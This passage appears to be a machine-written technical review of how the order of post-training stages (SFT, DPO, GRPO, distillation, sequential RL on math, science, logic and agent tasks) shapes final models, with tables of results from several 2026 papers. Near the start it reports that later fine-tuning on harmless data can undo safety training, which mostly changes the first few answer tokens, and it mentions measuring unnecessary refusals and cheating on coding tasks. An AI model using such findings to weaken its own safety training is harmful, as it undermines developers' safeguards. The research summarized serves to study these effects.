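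Much larger models show a similar pattern for safety. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) applied only the supervised stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared them with the production models, which had also been through RL. The two versions behaved much alike on 50,000 user prompts and on tests of unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on coding tasks. The team had not expected this and cautions that it may not hold for other model families. The later production stages may include their own safety training, so the match doesn't prove that RL without such training would have left safety intact.

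Later supervised training is a greater threat to safety than these results suggest. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safety training of instruction-tuned models. One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where the model begins to refuse or comply, so even a small change to those tokens can undo it. The review also cites a two-stage experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

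## Does the order of stages change the final model?

In the two-weight example, the final model depended on which loss came first. DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness also gave different models depending on which goal came first. Those DPO runs applied one method to two goals. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the goal and the questions the same and changed the order of the methods.

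### Swapping DPO and GRPO

They used multiple-choice opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For each of three attributes (party, education and religion), they picked two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and kept the questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. They built eleven training mixtures, varying the share of examples with one group's answer from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 and using the other group's answer in the rest. They trained three pretrained models on these mixtures: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

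Each model went through five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. SFT always came first because the pretrained models picked the first option on at least about 95 percent of questions. The last stage of each path used the uneven mixture and the earlier stages used a balanced one, so most models entered the last stage without a strong leaning.

A model amplifies an imbalance if its answers are more lopsided than its training data. For example, if 70 percent of the training examples give the Democratic answer and the trained model sides with Democrats on 90 percent of the questions where it sides with either party, the amplification is 20 points. A model that always sided with the majority would average 25 points over the eight uneven mixtures between 10 and 90 percent. The table gives the average amplification over these mixtures and all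 three attributes, for questions that the training data covered in different wording.

| Path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| SFT → DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| SFT → GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| SFT → DPO → GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| SFT → GRPO → DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 |

When training included both DPO and GRPO, ending with GRPO gave less amplification than ending with DPO in eight of the nine combinations of model and attribute. The order SFT, DPO, GRPO gave the least amplification on Llama and OLMo. On Qwen, SFT followed directly by GRPO gave less amplification than that three-stage order.

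Swapping DPO and GRPO also changes which method trains on the uneven data, but comparing paths with the same last stage removes that difference. A DPO stage on balanced data before GRPO cut amplification from 11.7 to 3.5 on Llama and from 12.8 to 4.0 on OLMo, but raised it from 2.1 to 5.6 on Qwen. A GRPO stage on balanced data before DPO made little difference on Llama and lowered amplification on OLMo and Qwen. The earlier stage therefore affected how strongly the model absorbed a later imbalance, even though its own data favored neither group.

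Liu and colleagues repeated the party experiments with three random seeds. Amplification typically varied by 1 to 5 points between seeds, and by 7 to 9 in three cases. The 17-point gap between the two orders on Llama is far larger than this variation, but the 4-point gap on OLMo is within it, because results for one of the two orders varied by almost 9 points.

Two checks make the ranking of paths less certain than it appears in the table. The score counts only the model's top answer. When the team used the full answer probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, and it fell most for SFT. When the team reversed the order of the options, the learned leaning also reversed in most cases, so the models had evidently learned to prefer certain option numbers as well as certain opinions.

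### How DPO may narrow what GRPO can learn

In these experiments, the model wrote eight answers per prompt during GRPO, and those that matched a randomly drawn target got the reward. If all eight choose the same option, they get the same reward, and GRPO has almost nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes this common because it pushes the model to strongly favor one answer.

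They measured confidence on a scale from 0, for probability spread evenly over the options, to 1, for certainty. After training on balanced data, confidence was below 0.25 for SFT alone and about 0.7 for SFT followed by DPO. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.25 corresponds to probabilities of about 79 and 21 percent, and 0.7 to about 95 and 5 percent. At the sampling temperature they used for GRPO, eight answers would all agree about 31 percent of the time at a confidence of 0.25 and 88 percent of the time at 0.7. DPO after GRPO doesn't have this problem, because its pairs come from a fixed dataset.

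The team offers this only as a possible explanation and did not measure how varied the GRPO samples were. The explanation fits the results for Llama and OLMo but not Qwen, where the DPO stage increased amplification. If it is right, the path with DPO amplified little because GRPO learned less. On Llama's party questions, SFT then GRPO produced 70 percent Democratic agreement from a 60 percent Democratic mixture. With DPO in between, the mixture had to be 80 percent Democratic to produce 74 percent agreement.

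### What a later stage can undo

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models a political leaning and then tried to remove it. They made eleven SFT versions of each model, and the Llama versions ranged from 0 to 99 percent agreement with Democrats. They then varied the mixture in the final stage of each path.

A second SFT stage completely overrode the old leaning. Whatever the starting point, roughly balanced data (a mixture between 40 and 60 percent) produced a balanced model. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had been, and reversing an extreme leaning took a clear majority of opposing answers. Paths with both DPO and GRPO were the most resistant to change. When GRPO came last, no mixture could balance 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models. When DPO came last, the figures were 3 for Llama, 7 for Qwen and 0 for OLMo.

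This doesn't show that SFT is inherently better at overwriting. The SFT stages used a learning rate 40 times that of DPO and GRPO, and DPO's gradients are small at the chosen β of 0.1. Models on the longer paths also had an advantage in resisting correction, because every stage before the last trained them on the original mixture. A model on a three-stage path therefore learned its leaning twice before the corrective stage began.

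Models with the same final score could still differ because of their earlier training. When told to disregard their instructions and give the opposing group's answer, Llama models that had been balanced since their first stage switched on 58 percent of the questions tested. Llama models that had begun with a clear party leaning and were then balanced by one later stage switched on only 5 to 7 percent. However, further training toward the opposing answers moved a model more easily if a later stage had already changed its first leaning. On Qwen, this training flipped 55 percent of answers in that case, compared with 20 percent when the first leaning had survived.

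### Erasing, constraining and recency

Suppose a developer trains on skill A and then skill B, tries the reverse order, and finds that the final models differ. Three separate effects could be responsible:

- **Erasing:** training on B makes the model forget some of skill A.
- **Constraining:** having trained on A, the model gains less from B than it otherwise would. It is the gap between B's score after both stages and its score after training on B alone.
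- **Recency:** the model leans toward whatever it trained on last. If this dominates, every skill scores best in the last position.

Separating these effects requires a score after each stage and a separate model trained on each skill alone, in addition to final scores from the two orders. In the opinion experiments, the second SFT stage erased the earlier leaning, while DPO before GRPO seems to have constrained what GRPO could learn. Recency could account for part of the gap between paths ending in DPO and paths ending in GRPO, since the uneven data always came last.

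### SFT, RL and distillation in different positions

In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested where on-policy distillation belongs in a sequence of training stages. Their main student was the pretrained Qwen3-4B and their teacher was Qwen3-14B. The student initially averaged 18.9 percent across six math tests and a graduate-level science test, while the teacher averaged 42.1 percent.

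When RL came first, distillation erased its gains. RL raised the student to 38.5 percent, close to the teacher, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4 percent, slightly below the 29.2 percent reached with distillation alone. Throughout distillation, the student's token probabilities still moved steadily closer to the teacher's. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher whether or not the answer is right, so it can replace a working method with one to which the teacher assigns higher probability.

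The result may not apply to GLM-5 or Nemotron-Cascade 2, because this teacher was a separate model that had not gone through the student's RL training, rather than an earlier checkpoint or close relative of the student.

A short SFT stage on the teacher's correct solutions prepared the student better for distillation. After 75 to 150 steps of SFT, the student peaked at about 35 percent during distillation, compared with 33.6 percent without SFT, and largely kept that score to the end. Longer SFT did not help further.

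The team then compared SFT on the teacher's verified solutions with distillation from the same teacher as ways to prepare a student for RL. They ran RL from several checkpoints of each, with the same settings. The table gives the range of final scores.

| Student | SFT, then RL (%) | Distillation, then RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7–19.6 | 20.1–21.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1–25.7 | 26.7–27.5 |
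| Qwen3-4B | 33.4–36.8 | 38.5–43.1 |

After RL, every distilled student was ahead of every SFT student of the same size. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the SFT students were slightly ahead on average when RL began, so they gained less from RL than the distilled students did. The smaller distilled students were already ahead before RL, which alone could explain their final lead. The ranges cover different starting checkpoints, not repeated runs with different seeds.

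In the earlier warm-up experiment, RL directly on the pretrained 4-billion-parameter student reached 38.5 percent, more than any of the runs that began with SFT. SFT may have held RL back, but Acikgoz and colleagues did not design the two experiments to be compared.

Loss of variety, the explanation proposed for DPO and GRPO, doesn't account for this gap. The distilled and SFT students overlapped in token entropy when RL began, and some SFT students with more variety still finished lower. The timing of the switch to RL mattered more. Starting RL after 50 steps of distillation, when the student's accuracy peaked, led to 43.1 percent, compared with 38.5 to 40.8 percent from later checkpoints, whose accuracy had already begun to fall.

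The largest gain came from first training the teacher with RL, which raised it from 42 to about 57 percent. A student distilled from that teacher reached 42.2 percent after 200 steps. Adding the short SFT stage brought the student to 43.8 percent, compared with 29.2 percent for distillation alone. The comparison holds the number of distillation steps fixed but leaves out the compute used to run RL on a 14-billion-parameter model.

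### Math before science

Order matters within RL too. *When Domains Interact* trained the pretrained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 5,000 problems from each of four domains: math, science, logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and a mixed set of other puzzles. It also trained a model on each domain alone, so its results can show whether a later stage erased what an earlier one taught or an earlier stage constrained what a later one could learn. The table gives the change in accuracy on each domain, in percentage points, relative to the model trained on that domain alone.

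| Order | Change in the first domain (erasing) | Change in the second domain (constraining) |
|---|---|---|
| Math → science | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Science → math | −12.9 | −5.0 |
| Logic → science | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Science → logic | −0.8 | −7.6 |
| Math → puzzles | −4.0 | −1.7 |
| Puzzles → math | −0.5 | −3.1 |

When the model trained on science and then math, it lost a third of its science score and ended up worse at math than if it had skipped science. Training in the opposite order hurt neither domain. Science training hurt logic in both orders. When science came second, it erased logic skills the model had already learned, and when science came first, it limited how well the model then learned logic. The final logic scores alone, 83.0 and 80.5, don't show that the causes differed.

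They also ran all six orders of math, science and logic, and one run on the three mixed together.

| Training | Math | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic → math → science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Math → logic → science | 82.6 | 35.9 | 83.0 | 67.1 |
| Math → science → logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Logic → science → math | 77.0 | 29.3 | 81.7 | 62.7 |
| Science → logic → math | 78.0 | 30.4 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
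| Science → math → logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

The three orders with math before science beat the three with science before math. The same was true when the researchers replaced logic with the other puzzles, so the pattern held across all twelve three-domain sequences.

Training on a subject last generally did not help it. Logic averaged 84.5 when it came first, 79.6 in the middle and 69.9 when it came last. Math also did best when it came first. Only science did better toward the end of the sequence, possibly because no math training came after it.

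Mixed training had the highest average in both sets of domains, though it beat the best order by less than 3 points in the set with logic and less than 1 point in the set with the other puzzles. Sequential training did better on math, where the best order also beat training on math alone.

These comparisons come from one small model, and the paper proposes no mechanism for the order effects. The scores also depend on how the researchers measured them. The model trained only on logic scored 97.7 percent in the evaluation during training and 88.1 percent in the final comparison, a gap as large as many of the order effects.

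### Rigidity and gradient surgery

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* reports the same kind of test on math and chat with Qwen2.5-7B, using two passes through each domain's data. Constraining, which the paper calls rigidity, was worse when math came first. A model trained on math and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained on chat alone. A model trained on chat and then math scored only 1.3 points lower on math than a model trained on math alone. Erasing was worse when chat came first, because the later math training sharply reduced chat scores, while chat training after math reduced math scores less.

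Considering only forgetting would favor training on math first, while considering only rigidity would favor chat first. The two orders gave similar trade-offs overall, though chat before math did slightly better on average. Adding a third stage on instruction following to the chat-then-math order further lowered performance on both.

The researchers attribute rigidity to a loss of variety in the model's answers. Math training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it, so a model that began with math had fewer kinds of answers to explore when chat training started. They recommend training first on the domains that keep answers varied. This recommendation agrees with the first Nemotron-Cascade recipe, which put RLHF before math. It fits less well with the finding that math should come before science, unless science training reduces variety even more than math training does, which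 neither study measured.

Mixing the two domains did not solve the problem. Mixed runs generally scored better on chat and worse on math than sequential runs. Even with 90 percent math data, the model lagged behind one trained only on math. The gradients for math and chat often conflicted, so a step that helped one could hurt the other.

Gradient surgery, an existing technique, removes the conflicting part before each update. If two gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative dot product, each one loses its component along the other:

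g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂

and likewise for g₂. The model then follows the sum of the two corrected gradients. Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), whose dot product is −1. The plain sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress at all on the first task. The corrected gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their sum, (0.5, 1.5), makes progress on both.

The paper's method does this separately for each module of the network, such as an attention layer, because conflicts tend to occur in particular modules. Compared with ordinary mixed RL, it raised the average score across math, chat and instruction following by 4.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B. The method needs both gradients at the same step, so it doesn't help a developer who trains on one domain at a time.

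### Sequential training of agents

Agent training can add stages that differ from each other far more than math and chat do. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained model with RL on four tasks in order: math, search with one tool, customer service for an online shop with up to fifteen tools, and instruction following. The two stages with tools began with a short round of SFT to teach the format of tool calls. The table gives scores on the test closest to each stage's training.

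| After stage | Math (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | E-commerce (τ³-Retail) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Math | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| E-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The e-commerce stage erased the gains in math and nearly all of those in search. These drops are among the largest in the experiments on sequential RL, and the SFT at the start of the stage may have contributed. Wang and colleagues found that SFT changed the model more broadly than RL did, which fits the other evidence that supervised stages overwrite more.

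The search score then recovered 19 points during the last stage, which trained instruction following, not search. A deleted skill can't return without practice, so e-commerce training more likely changed how the model approached requests, and instruction-following training partly reversed that change. The math score recovered much less, so the model may have lost some of its math skill.

To locate the damage, the team had each later checkpoint predict, token by token, text the model had written after the math stage. At most positions, the math model had put almost all its probability on one token, and later checkpoints still ranked that token first. Nearly all the change was at the few positions where the math model had spread its probability over several tokens. Those are plausibly the points where a solution can branch, which would explain how a model can lose most of its math accuracy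 while its predictions stay mostly the same.

They also trained a separate model on each task and compared the directions the weights moved. The directions were only partly aligned, and the sequential model never quite reached any of the single-task ones. They avoid the order problem by giving each domain its own small RL-trained adapter, with a router to select among them.

The team deliberately tested only one order, arguing that real pipelines add skills according to their prerequisites. The experiment therefore shows heavy erasing of earlier skills in a plausible sequence, but it can't show whether another order would have avoided it. It also can't separate erasing from recency, since every skill scored best right after its own stage.

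A drop in score caused by how a model writes its answers can also depend on earlier training. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran the same RL on code with two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The pretrained version's score on MATH-500 fell from 56.4 to 50.8, while the instruction-tuned version's rose from 69.0 to 72.0. They attribute the drop to the rigid structure of the code data, which led the pretrained model to write math answers in formats that the scoring program couldn't read. Earlier post-training appears to have prevented this in the instruction-tuned version.

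### Model sizes behind each result

Of the orders compared here, only distillation or SFT before RL has been tested at several model sizes, and the same order did best with students of 1.5, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues tested three model families at 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also repeated their five paths on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but reported only the average over the paths, so their results don't show whether swapping DPO and GRPO mattered there. The evidence on math and science comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model, and the evidence on chat and math comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

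The best order for a small model may not be the best for a larger one. NVIDIA reversed the order of the RLHF and instruction-following stages for the larger Nemotron-Cascade 2, which is weak evidence for this because the reward model had also changed.
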